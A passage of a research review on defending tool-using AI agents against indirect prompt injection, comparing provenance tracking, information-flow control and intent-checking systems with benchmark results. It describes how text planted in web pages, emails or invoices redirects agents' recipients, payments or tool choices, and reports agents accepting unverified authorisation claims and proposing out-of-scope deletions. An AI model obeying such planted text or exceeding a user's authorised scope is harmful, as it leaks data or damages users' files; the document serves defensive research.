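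Later Claude models act on planted text less often in coding tasks. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If the 0.41% counts scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is close to immune to these attacks. If it counts single attempts, and each has an independent chance, an attacker who made all 200 would succeed more than half the time.

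The 2.09% for Opus 4.8 is also higher than the zero for the older Opus 4.6, most likely because the attacks got stronger. Anthropic changed its tests in the same period, and measured Claude Sonnet 5's improvement over Sonnet 4.6 partly on a new benchmark. Rates from different system cards therefore don't form a trend, and comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable.

On that basis, models kept improving through September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that it is the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also reported that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models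 to follow some malicious instructions.

The September card for Fable 5.1 contains a similar warning. In a broad audit of the model's behaviour, it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The audit didn't test planted text, but an attacker can easily write that the user has already approved something, and a model that has learned to spot suspicious orders may still believe that claim.

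## Can software check where each argument came from?

Software outside the model can record where each value came from and refuse a tool call if, for example, the recipient of an email came from a web page. This can block the call even when the model has accepted a false claim of approval and filled in the attacker's value. An attacker can't get past this check by rewording the page, because the software compares sources and ignores wording. But the check depends on accurate records, which are hard to keep once a language model has processed the text.

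### Labels, propagation and checks

Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes prototypes for AI agents, breaks it into three steps:

1. *Label the data.* Every piece of data that enters the agent gets two labels. The integrity label states whether the source is trusted, and the confidentiality label states who may read the data.
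2. *Propagate the labels.* Anything the agent derives from labelled data gets a label at least as strict as those of its sources.
3. *Check before acting.* Before each tool call, software compares the labels with a written policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

If one source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. If the sources have different permitted readers, only people who may read all of them may read the result. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to have them yet, has written to ask about them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco the second. A reply that draws on both has only one permitted reader:

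*{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}*

The software therefore won't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. This prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

In an ordinary program, a tracker can easily follow a value from one variable to the next. But an outside observer can't reliably tell which parts of a language model's context led to a given word, so the safe assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read. Once the agent has read a single web page, even a recipient that the user typed therefore counts as untrusted when the model copies it into a call.

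Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how much that assumption reduces an agent's performance on the AgentDojo benchmark. They added labels and policies to a simple agent running on GPT-4o. Without any attack, the share of tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack setting and from 98.8% to 37.5% in the banking setting. There was no such drop in the travel setting, because the policies let many of its tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked.

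### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this cost by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. They build on the dual-LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023 and Choi and colleagues later tested. The planning model calls the tools, and the quarantined model reads the untrusted text. The emailed summary then takes three steps:

1. The planning model requests the web page. The software stores the page in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
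2. The planning model asks for a summary of that variable. The quarantined model writes it, and the software stores it in a second variable.
3. The planning model calls `send_email` with the address from the user's request and the name of the second variable. The software inserts the summary just before the tool runs.

The planning model never receives the page, so text on the page can't make it change the recipient. That text can still make the quarantined model produce a distorted summary.

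CaMeL, built by some of the researchers behind AgentDojo, works out from the user's request which tools to call and how data should pass between them, then holds the agent to that plan. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the plan can't depend on anything the tools return. So the agent can't carry out "do everything on my to-do list", because it has to read the list before it can choose the tools.

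In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks, and an average run took 26.6 seconds.

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a tool result in a variable only if reading the result would make the agent's context less trusted or more confidential. The planning model can also open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label, and the policies may block later calls.

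A restricted question can avoid that. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planning model needs to know only whether there is a request, so the quarantined model is allowed to answer only yes or no. Someone who controls the email can influence that answer but can't fit a new instruction into it. A policy can therefore let the agent continue. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants for the calendar tool, though these details may still be false.

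In tests on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent without policy checks. FIDES let 21 through with its policies off and none with them on.

| Setting | Simple agent, no policies | Simple agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

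The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when not under attack. FIDES recovered part of the loss in every setting except travel, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. FIDES did better with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, so some of the remaining loss should shrink as models improve. Many of the other failures were intentional. Several bank tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent.

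The labels in this test favoured the defence. AgentDojo doesn't mark which data is trusted, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This meant that no attack in the test could arrive through a field labelled trusted. Developers can't label a real application this way because they don't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

The completion rates may also understate how well such systems work in practice. A task counts as failed if the policy blocks a necessary call, but a real application could ask the user to approve the call. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how often an agent has to ask. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies so it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

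Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But one careless "yes" makes the whole email trusted, including any planted instruction the user overlooked.

Developers can already try these ideas. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. If a developer doesn't label a tool's results, the software treats them as trusted and public, which is the less safe default. Once the agent reads an untrusted GitHub issue, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the issue from the context.

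GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support. According to Microsoft, GitHub's server for connecting agents to code labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. That rule is easy to apply, but a private repository may contain text that an employee copied from outside.

### PACT's rules for each argument

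Fan and colleagues designed PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) in 2026 so that content from a web page could fill the body of an email but not the recipient field. Each tool has a contract that gives every argument one of six roles and a minimum level of trust.

| Role | What the argument does | Examples | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Determines whom or what the action reaches | Recipient, web address, file path | USER |
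| Command | Determines what the software executes | Shell command, query that changes a database | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Gives access | Password, access token | TRUSTED |
| Content | Carries material | Message body, summary, report | EXTERNAL |
| Selector | Picks out an object | Identifier, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Changes how the tool behaves | Setting that allows overwriting | A cautious default |

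An argument's name doesn't always reveal its role. A "query" is content when it goes to a search engine but a command when it changes a database, so PACT needs a contract for each tool.

The trust levels have a fixed order:

*TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL*

TRUSTED covers constants from the agent's own software, and USER covers what the user has written. TOOL_OUTPUT covers structured results from internal tools. EXTERNAL covers web pages, emails, retrieved files and data from outside services.

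Every value carries a tag with three parts: the set of its origins (*O*), its trust level (*t*) and any obligations (*B*), which are requirements that the agent must meet before using the value. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

*merge((O₁, t₁, B₁), (O₂, t₂, B₂)) = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(t₁, t₂), B₁ ∪ B₂)*

A value made by combining two others keeps all the origins and obligations of both and takes the lower of their trust levels. Mixing a user's words with a web page therefore can't make the page more trusted.

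Just before a tool runs, PACT checks three conditions for each argument:

- Its trust level is at least the minimum in the contract.
- None of its origins is on the contract's list of forbidden origins for that argument.
- The agent has met all of its obligations.

If any argument fails any condition, PACT blocks the call.

The list of origins catches attacks that the trust level alone might miss. Suppose an agent passes text from a web page through an internal formatting tool and then uses the result to configure a server. The formatted text may be labeled with the trust level TOOL_OUTPUT, but its origins still include the web page. When Fan and colleagues switched off the tracking of origins across steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks that PACT stopped fell from 100% to 80%.

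### The emailed summary, with and without an attack

Suppose the user types the manager's address in the request. In the benign run, the agent copies that address into the recipient field. In the attacked run, it takes an address from the web page instead. The message body is a summary of the page in both runs.

| Argument | Minimum trust | Benign run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (target) | USER | Origin: user. Trust: USER. Passes | Origin: web page. Trust: EXTERNAL. Fails |
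| Body (content) | EXTERNAL | Origins: user and web page. Trust: EXTERNAL. Passes | Origins: user and web page. Trust: EXTERNAL. Passes |
| Whole call | | Runs | Blocked |

The body combines the user's instructions with the page's text, so the merge rule gives it the lower of the two trust levels, EXTERNAL. That level is enough for a content argument. The attacker's address is also EXTERNAL, but a target argument requires USER, so the address doesn't qualify.

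A monitor that gives the whole call a single trust level can't distinguish these two runs. It assigns the call the level of its least trusted argument, which is EXTERNAL in both runs. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, both calls pass or both fail, so the monitor is wrong about one of them.

Fan and colleagues prove this for any monitor that judges a call by its least trusted argument. They oversimplify by including FIDES in that group. Costa and colleagues explain that a FIDES policy can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message. But the policies they tested on AgentDojo didn't check individual arguments, so those results don't show how well FIDES would work with such a rule.

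PACT's default rule would block a legitimate email when the user writes "my manager" and leaves the agent to find the address, because a result from the company directory has the level TOOL_OUTPUT, which is below USER. The developer can allow an exception by having a trusted procedure certify the address, for example after the user confirms it. The certificate applies only to the failed condition and to specified roles, and the address keeps its origins. Developers have to set up such procedures for each tool that needs them. Certifying every address in the directory would also allow emails to colleagues the user never meant to contact.

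### Tests with perfect labels

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule on 17 cases, with the correct roles and origins supplied in advance. The cases included nine legitimate actions and eight attacks, and covered email, files, code and calendars.

| Safeguard | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| FIDES (reimplemented) | 6 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| CaMeL (reimplemented) | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 |
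| PACT | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

The researchers compared the rules using their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL, which leave out much of the original systems. The real CaMeL might allow more of the legitimate actions than their version did, because a dual-LLM design can handle "summarise this and send it" by passing the summary in a variable.

PACT's perfect score follows almost directly from its design, because the cases depend on the difference between content and authority, and PACT was given the correct label for every value. It also made no errors on 50 further scenarios or on 30 attacks created after the researchers fixed the contracts. These results support the logic of the rule but don't show how often labels will be correct in real use.

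In a separate comparison, PACT stopped every attack at all three levels of contract detail, but it allowed more legitimate actions when the contracts were more detailed. It allowed 8.3% of legitimate actions when it treated each call as a single unit and demanded the highest level of trust, 58.3% when it applied one threshold to all of a tool's arguments, and 100% when it used separate rules for each role.

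### Tests with automatic labels

The researchers then ran PACT on AgentDojo without supplying the labels by hand. Software wrote 74 contracts from the tools' descriptions and worked out the origin of each value as the agent ran. They used all 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Each injection task gives the agent one attacker's goal. Each cell in the table lists utility first and then security, the share of injection tasks that failed.

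| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% / 92.6% | 19.6% / 88.9% | 11.3% / 100% | 18.6% / 100% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% / 88.9% | 59.8% / 85.2% | 29.9% / 100% | 45.4% / 100% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% / 96.3% | 50.5% / 96.3% | 29.9% / 100% | 38.1% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% / 96.3% | 48.5% / 96.3% | 28.9% / 100% | 42.3% / 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% / 88.9% | 55.7% / 88.9% | 30.9% / 100% | 46.4% / 100% |

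Fan and colleagues emphasise the last three models, which they call the strongest. On these, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL (8 to 15 more tasks out of 97). Calling these models the strongest is odd, because Qwen-plus completed more tasks than any other model when it had no defence.

PACT's gain in security is much less certain than its gain in utility over CaMeL. Without any defence, the models already resisted 88.9% to 96.3% of the 27 attacks, so PACT stopped only one to three that would otherwise have succeeded. Even a perfect result on 27 independent attempts would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 10.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On the three models that the researchers emphasise, PACT also completed 4 to 13 fewer ordinary tasks than the undefended agent.

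The paper's security figures for PACT on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus are also inconsistent. Both are 100% in the table but 96.3% in the text, which would mean one attack succeeded on each model. In a further experiment on the value of roles, PACT had 18.6% utility and 96.3% security. That utility matches the Qwen-turbo figure, which suggests the text is right about at least that model.

On 20 real tools, the automatic system assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4%. If PACT wrongly labels a message body as a target, it blocks a harmless email. If it gives text from a web page the same trust level as the user's own words, it may let an attacker choose the recipient. Fan and colleagues consider excessive trust in a tool's output the most important remaining weakness, and found that provenance errors mainly affected chains from web pages to emails.

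Systematic labelling errors were more dangerous than random ones. PACT still stopped 88% of attacks with half of the roles wrong at random and extra policies in place, but only 40% with every target mislabelled as content. A developer could prevent such mislabelling by checking the contracts by hand. In a seven-day trial, the researchers needed 75 minutes to set up contracts for 15 tools, and PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. These results are encouraging, but seven days of routine work provide little evidence of how PACT would fare against an attacker who knew its labelling rules.

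### Tracing a value that the model has reworded

An address is fairly easy to trace, because the agent normally has to copy it exactly. PACT looks for an exact match in the user's request and in earlier tool results. If it finds none, it looks for a simple transformation of a known value. If the origin of an authority-bearing argument is still unclear, PACT assigns it a low trust level. It sends other unclear cases to a language model, whose guess may be wrong.

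A command or search query is harder to trace, since the model may compose it from several sources. *Ghost in the Agent*, by Cai and colleagues, introduces NeuroTaint, which reconstructs the links between sources and tool calls from the log of a completed run. It looks for several kinds of evidence:

- It adds a unique marker to each tool result and checks whether the marker appears in a later argument.
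- It searches for shared wording, and then for passages with a similar meaning in different words.
- If the text shows no link, it replaces the suspect source with neutral text and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the same call.
- It saves the labels alongside the agent's stored memories, so that it can trace text from one session to the next.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios. In half of them, untrusted material reached or influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found the link in 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. The researchers' version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. This comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is meant to block calls that untrusted text might have influenced, without establishing whether it did.

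Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved material that the agent had reworded repeatedly or retrieved from memory much later. In the other three, the source had changed the agent's decision but left little trace in the arguments. Because NeuroTaint analyzes a run only after it ends, it can help a company investigate a leaked document but can't stop the email that leaked it.

During the run, Agent-Sentry requires the agent's own model to record the source of each argument and whether the model copied, derived or generated the value. Software removes these notes before the tool runs. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the notes aren't always reliable, since an attacker who manipulates the model may also cause it to record the wrong source.

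Agent-Sentry therefore compares the notes with the original text. If the notes list the user as the source of an account number, but the number appears in an email, the software counts this as a warning sign. It then compares the call with patterns from earlier legitimate runs. If the result is unclear, it checks whether sensitive values have appeared before and come from trusted sources. A language model decides the cases that are still unclear.

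Sequeira and Iqbal report that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn while allowing 95.1% of legitimate runs. But they tested the system on the same recorded runs they had fitted it to. When they held some runs back for testing, which is a better guide to performance on new tasks, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs, still far more than the 31.0% that CaMeL allowed. A version that used machine learning for the first step allowed only 69.1% of legitimate runs, probably because it had just 126 to learn from.

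The wording of the attack made little difference to Agent-Sentry, which blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks in each of three styles. This is expected from a system that mostly checks sources. However, all three styles came from existing attack collections, and the tests replayed recorded runs, so attackers could not adapt.

According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, which catalogues benchmarks for agents' records, no benchmark yet tests provenance tracing from beginning to end. The survey also found that few systems report any protection against tampering with the records.

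### Harm that correct labels don't prevent

Even perfect tracking of where each argument came from would leave several kinds of harm possible. For example, an email's body could still carry false claims and fraudulent links. Costa and colleagues similarly note that an email could cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary. They could require trusted text in the body as well, but then the agent couldn't summarise a stranger's email for anyone else.

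When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill. Sequeira and Iqbal say that Agent-Sentry can't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks like a real one except for the attacker's account number. The software can correctly record that the number came from the invoice, but it has no evidence that the invoice is fake. A list of known suppliers' accounts would help here, but it would require an extra check whenever the user pays someone new.

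An attacker may also leave the arguments alone and change which tool the agent calls. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a project folder, and a planted note causes the agent to delete the folder. The path came from the user, so PACT accepts it as a target. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantee. FIDES can block the deletion if its policy requires both the path and the decision to call the tool to come from a trusted context. CaMeL sets the sequence of tools before the agent reads the note.

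The order of the calls can also reveal information, even if no private text leaves the system. If an agent contacts a specialist's website only when a medical file contains a certain diagnosis, the site's owner may learn the diagnosis from the visit. FIDES guarantees confidentiality for direct flows of data but not for these indirect ones. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing indirect flows as well would be too restrictive, because the agent could do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading private data.

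In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine provenance with a separate check on what the user has authorised. Their system traces values partly by looking for exact copies and known encodings of protected text, and they acknowledge that this misses paraphrases, translations and text split into pieces. The second check works out from the user's request which actions, resources and arguments are permitted, and compares each call with that list.

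PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced utility by at most three percentage points. Its mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter configuration than the one tested, so these results don't show that PACE can provide the guarantees with the same small loss of utility. When Li and colleagues tested the components separately on 1,167 cases, most of the gain in security came from checking what the user had authorised.

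## Can software check that the user meant this value?

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the quarterly summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Nobody planted the address, and a provenance check accepts it because the company trusts its directory. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027), a conference paper released in November 2026, calls this a trusted-but-unauthorized value. It comes from a trusted source, but the user didn't ask for it. Such a value can come from an outdated directory entry, an old email thread or a document that a dishonest employee has planted.

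A stricter rule about sources doesn't help. PACT's default rule would block both the legal team's address and the real manager's. The two addresses come from the same directory, so the software can't choose between them without knowing whom the user meant.

Agent frameworks often don't check whether the user meant a particular value. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), these frameworks control which tools an agent may use but don't check whether a particular account or address is allowed.

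### How INTENTFLOW tests a value

INTENTFLOW, the prototype that Ameur and colleagues built, sits between the agent's model and its tools and checks each call before it runs:

1. *Write an intent contract.* GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turns the user's request into a list of what the user has authorised. The list contains the action and any recipient, participants, file path, date, database query or endpoint (the web address that receives a query).
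2. *Resolve names.* A hand-made list of 77 aliases converts phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. A second list does the same for endpoints.
3. *Find each value's source.* The software converts every argument in the call to a standard form, which exposes tricks such as look-alike letters. It then traces the argument to the request, an internal document, a document containing an attack, a mixture or an unknown source.
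4. *Apply a two-part test.* An authority-bearing argument passes only if the user's intent authorises the value and the value's source is allowed for that role.
5. *Give a verdict.* The verdict is to allow the call, sanitise it by rewriting some content, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. The strictest verdict on any argument applies to the whole call.
6. *Fix the approved call.* The software records a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and arguments. It recomputes the hash just before the tool runs and refuses the call if the two differ.

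The contract comes from the request alone, so text on a web page can't add a recipient to it. The table shows how the test treats three possible recipients.

| Address in the call | Where the agent found it | Allowed source? | Matches the contract? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's | Web page | No | No | Block |
| Legal team's | Company directory | Yes | No | Block |
| Manager's | Company directory | Yes | Yes | Allow |

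The prototype's authorisation check is looser than the table suggests, because it also accepts almost any text that appears in the request. For example, it accepts a fragment of an email address the user typed, and it accepts a file path as a place to write even if the user named that file only to be read.

### What the intent check added

The main test used 200 synthetic attacks, each paired with a similar legitimate task.

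| Safeguard | Attacks executed | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (100%) | 200 |
| Provenance alone | 101 (50.5%) | 200 |
| Intent alone | 74 (37.0%) | 200 |
| INTENTFLOW, basic version | 48 (24.0%) | 200 |
| INTENTFLOW, hardened version | 24 (12.0%) | 200 |

The hardened version adds the endpoint list and a check on the structure of database queries, and it blocks whatever it can't resolve. It completed 46 of 50 harder legitimate tasks, the same number as provenance alone.

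None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments got past the hardened version. All 24 successful attacks changed an email subject, an event description or the text of a file. INTENTFLOW stopped no attacks on those three fields, so the 12.0% attack success rate depends on how many attacks on those fields the benchmark contains.

Comparing values with the contract was enough to stop all 126 attacks on recipients, participants, paths and endpoints. The query check stopped another 34, and provenance accounted for at most 16. Provenance would probably matter more if the contracts contained mistakes, because it could catch some of the values they wrongly allowed.

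The intent check also helped when the source labels were wrong. In a separate set of 40 attacks, a trusted document contained a block of outside text that no label marked as dangerous. The version that used provenance alone executed all 40 attacks, and the hardened version executed none.

A further test included 50 legitimate tasks and 50 wrong values that came from trusted internal material but were unauthorized. A system that checked only provenance executed all 50 wrong calls, while INTENTFLOW executed none of them and completed every legitimate task.

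A simple check modelled on CaMeL also blocked all 50 wrong calls, but it rejected 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks. It accepted a value only if the request contained it word for word, so it would reject a correct address if the user had written only "my manager". Three of the rejected tasks referred to a person in this way, and 13 referred to an endpoint.

The real CaMeL can plan a directory lookup, so it would probably complete many of these tasks. But if the directory is outdated, it might send the email to the wrong address.

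### Content that the user didn't mean to send

The intent check can confirm the recipient and still let through a message the user would not have approved. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested a related problem, in which the agent is allowed to read private information but not to send it to a particular service. They asked five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models to prepare a product offer from an invented customer profile. In most sessions, a policy restricted the use of details such as age and income, while an untrusted memo claimed the tool needed them.

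Individual models included protected details in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions. The strictest privacy instruction reduced the overall rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. The data was synthetic and nothing left the researchers' computer, but a real tool would have received those details in an otherwise valid call.

Dong and colleagues propose checking each field against the purpose of the call and its destination. This could keep a customer's income out of a marketing request, but someone has to write down which uses are acceptable.

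### What the tests took for granted

Ameur and colleagues gave the software the correct intent contract in nearly all of these tests. Once the software has the manager's address, it can easily reject every other address, so the perfect score on trusted-but-unauthorized values is unsurprising. The researchers also supplied each argument's role and, in the main test, marked which documents contained attacks.

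As a check, GPT-4o-mini wrote the contracts for all 400 tasks in the main test, and no decision changed. The paper says this suggests that the benchmark doesn't test this step very hard, and it doesn't report how accurate the contracts were.

Finding the roles automatically was much less reliable. Among 150 arguments from six outside connectors, the software missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. A missed argument skips the strict test, so an attacker's address could pass as ordinary content. The researchers have not tested INTENTFLOW with automatic contracts and automatic roles together.

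The alias lists can go out of date. If the user changes teams and nobody updates the list, "my manager" still means the old manager. INTENTFLOW would then approve the outdated address and could block the correct one.

Incomplete or mismatched lists already caused trouble in the tests:

- On 40 tasks adapted from AgentDojo, INTENTFLOW blocked all 20 attacks but also 5 of the 20 legitimate tasks, because the list gave a different endpoint from the one the task needed.
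- In a separate test of endpoints, it blocked all 30 attacks but completed only 14 of the 30 legitimate requests.

A version that asks the user about unresolved endpoints completed 28 of those 30 requests, but the researchers assumed the user would answer every question correctly. In the test of trusted-but-unauthorized values, this version referred 40 of the 50 wrong calls to the user. The researchers counted all 40 as blocked, although the calls would have run if the user had approved them.

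In these comparisons, Ameur and colleagues used their own simplified versions of the rival systems, and they don't claim that INTENTFLOW is better than the originals. They also tested INTENTFLOW with a live agent running on GPT-4o-mini. In 110 attacks, the agent proposed 17 calls with the attacker's value, and INTENTFLOW blocked all 17. This is encouraging, but 17 calls from one older model is a small sample.

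### When the request leaves the choice open

No software can extract a restriction that the user never stated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The benchmark's answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and an automatic permission checker approved it.

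In tests on similar administration tasks, the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the benchmark's limits. Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change. With this sentence included, the checkers approved 8–26% of the same out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

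This is a best case because the sentences contained the same rules the researchers used to judge the actions. Users often won't think of the relevant rule until an agent has broken it. Still, the results suggest that a clearer request can help more than a better checker.

A detailed contract doesn't remove the ambiguity if a model has to guess what belongs in it. In *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one model listed the objects it intended to change, and a second model checked that list against the user's words. When the request covered a range of objects, such as "my stale jobs" for certain tickets, the list could be precise and still name someone else's jobs. The second model had no information about who owned the jobs, so it had no basis for rejecting the list.

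Across the designs they compared, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything changed a wrong object. None of these errors occurred when the request gave an exact identifier. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) likewise concludes that the main remaining difficulty is recording the user's intent precisely enough.

Software can at least distinguish values the user has approved from those the agent has inferred. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that email tools do this for recipients. The application could then ask the user about inferred recipients and send emails to approved ones without interruption.

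### Values the user can't know in advance

A user who asks an agent to book a flight doesn't know the flight number yet, so an intent contract can't contain it. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) introduces AuthGraph, which instead specifies where each value should come from.

A planning model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, then writes down which tools the task should need and which tool should supply each important argument. A second model later reconstructs what the agent did, and a checker compares that reconstruction with the plan. Planted text can mislead the agent and the second model, but it can't change the original plan.

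In the researchers' example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a planted flight code. The plan requires the code to come from the flight search. The checker doesn't find the planted code in those results, so it blocks the booking. A check that only tested the code's format would have accepted it.

With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79% to 76%. Without its check on where arguments came from, the attack success rate was 18%. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, the attack success rate fell from 39% to 2% with AuthGraph, and the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 51%.

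AuthGraph accepts a wrong value if it comes from the expected tool. For example, if the plan lets the company directory supply recipients, AuthGraph accepts the legal team's address even when it is the wrong one. Ameur and colleagues point out this difference from INTENTFLOW, but nobody has tested how often AuthGraph's plans would allow such an error. AuthGraph suits values that the agent has to discover, but when the request already identifies the value, INTENTFLOW is a better fit.

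Sometimes the user gives a rule for working out a value instead of stating it. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a request to pay a quarter of the user's balance at one bank from an account at another. In the paper's system, PAuth, the paying bank derives the expected transfer from the request, and the other bank signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, PAuth allows a payment of $100 but not $101.

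A spending limit is much less exact, because an agent with a $500 limit could pay $499 when the user had asked it to pay $100. PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its benchmark and blocked all 634 altered calls. It depends on the request being unambiguous and on each service supplying correct data about its own records, so an outdated directory could still cause it to accept a wrong value.

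PACE, by Li and colleagues, also compares each call with what the user authorised. The permission it derives from the request can include a budget and an expiry time. The comparison covers the call's concrete effects, such as writing to a particular file.

The researchers tested PACE's components separately, using a Qwen model on a sample of AgentDojo cases. Without any defence, 37.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 76.8% of ordinary tasks. Blocking suspicious data flows stopped every attack, but the agent completed just 13.6% of ordinary tasks. Checking effects against the user's permission also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 64.6%.

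In this case, knowing what the user had authorised prevented a lot of unnecessary blocking. However, the drop in completed tasks varied between benchmarks. On a sample of AgentDyn cases, the full system cut completed tasks from 66.7% to 33.3%, a far bigger drop than on the complete benchmark. The researchers also prepared policies for each benchmark in advance, and a general assistant would need similar rules for all of its tools.

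### Making sure the approved call is the one that runs

A correct verdict doesn't protect the user if the arguments change afterwards. An agent could get approval to email the manager and then replace the address before the tool runs. INTENTFLOW prevents this with a hash, which would no longer match if the address changed.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares binding an approval to a specific call with European payment rules, which tie a payer's code to one amount and one payee. The paper found that four of eight systems for running agents could execute a different call from the one approved.

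The software has to put the call into a standard form before computing the hash. *Faramesh* (2026) gives the example of two refund requests that list the same customer, amount and currency in a different order, which should produce the same hash because they have the same effect. The software can also use a fixed list to treat "prod" and "production" as the same target, but a mistake in that list could make two different targets look identical.

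A confirmation can also be too easy to reuse. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a user's confirmation applies to one exact proposal and one version of the data behind it, and the agent can use it only once. If the data changes, the software needs a new confirmation.

A tool call may identify a file only by its path. Someone could replace the file at that path after approval, and a hash of the arguments would still match. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) compares two remedies. The software can hash the file's contents and check the hash again before use, which detects a replacement, or it can keep a copy of the approved file and send that.

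An exact match doesn't guarantee that an action still means what it did when the user approved it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined permissions that agents keep and reuse. Some attacks succeeded even when the software required the same action on the same resource, because the circumstances had changed. An email address can stay the same after its owner stops being the user's manager, so the hash will still match.

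## Do people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

Many agents show an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse one action before it runs. Software checks often rely on this prompt when they can't decide. For example, the 40 wrong calls that INTENTFLOW passed to the user were harmless only if the user would have refused them all.

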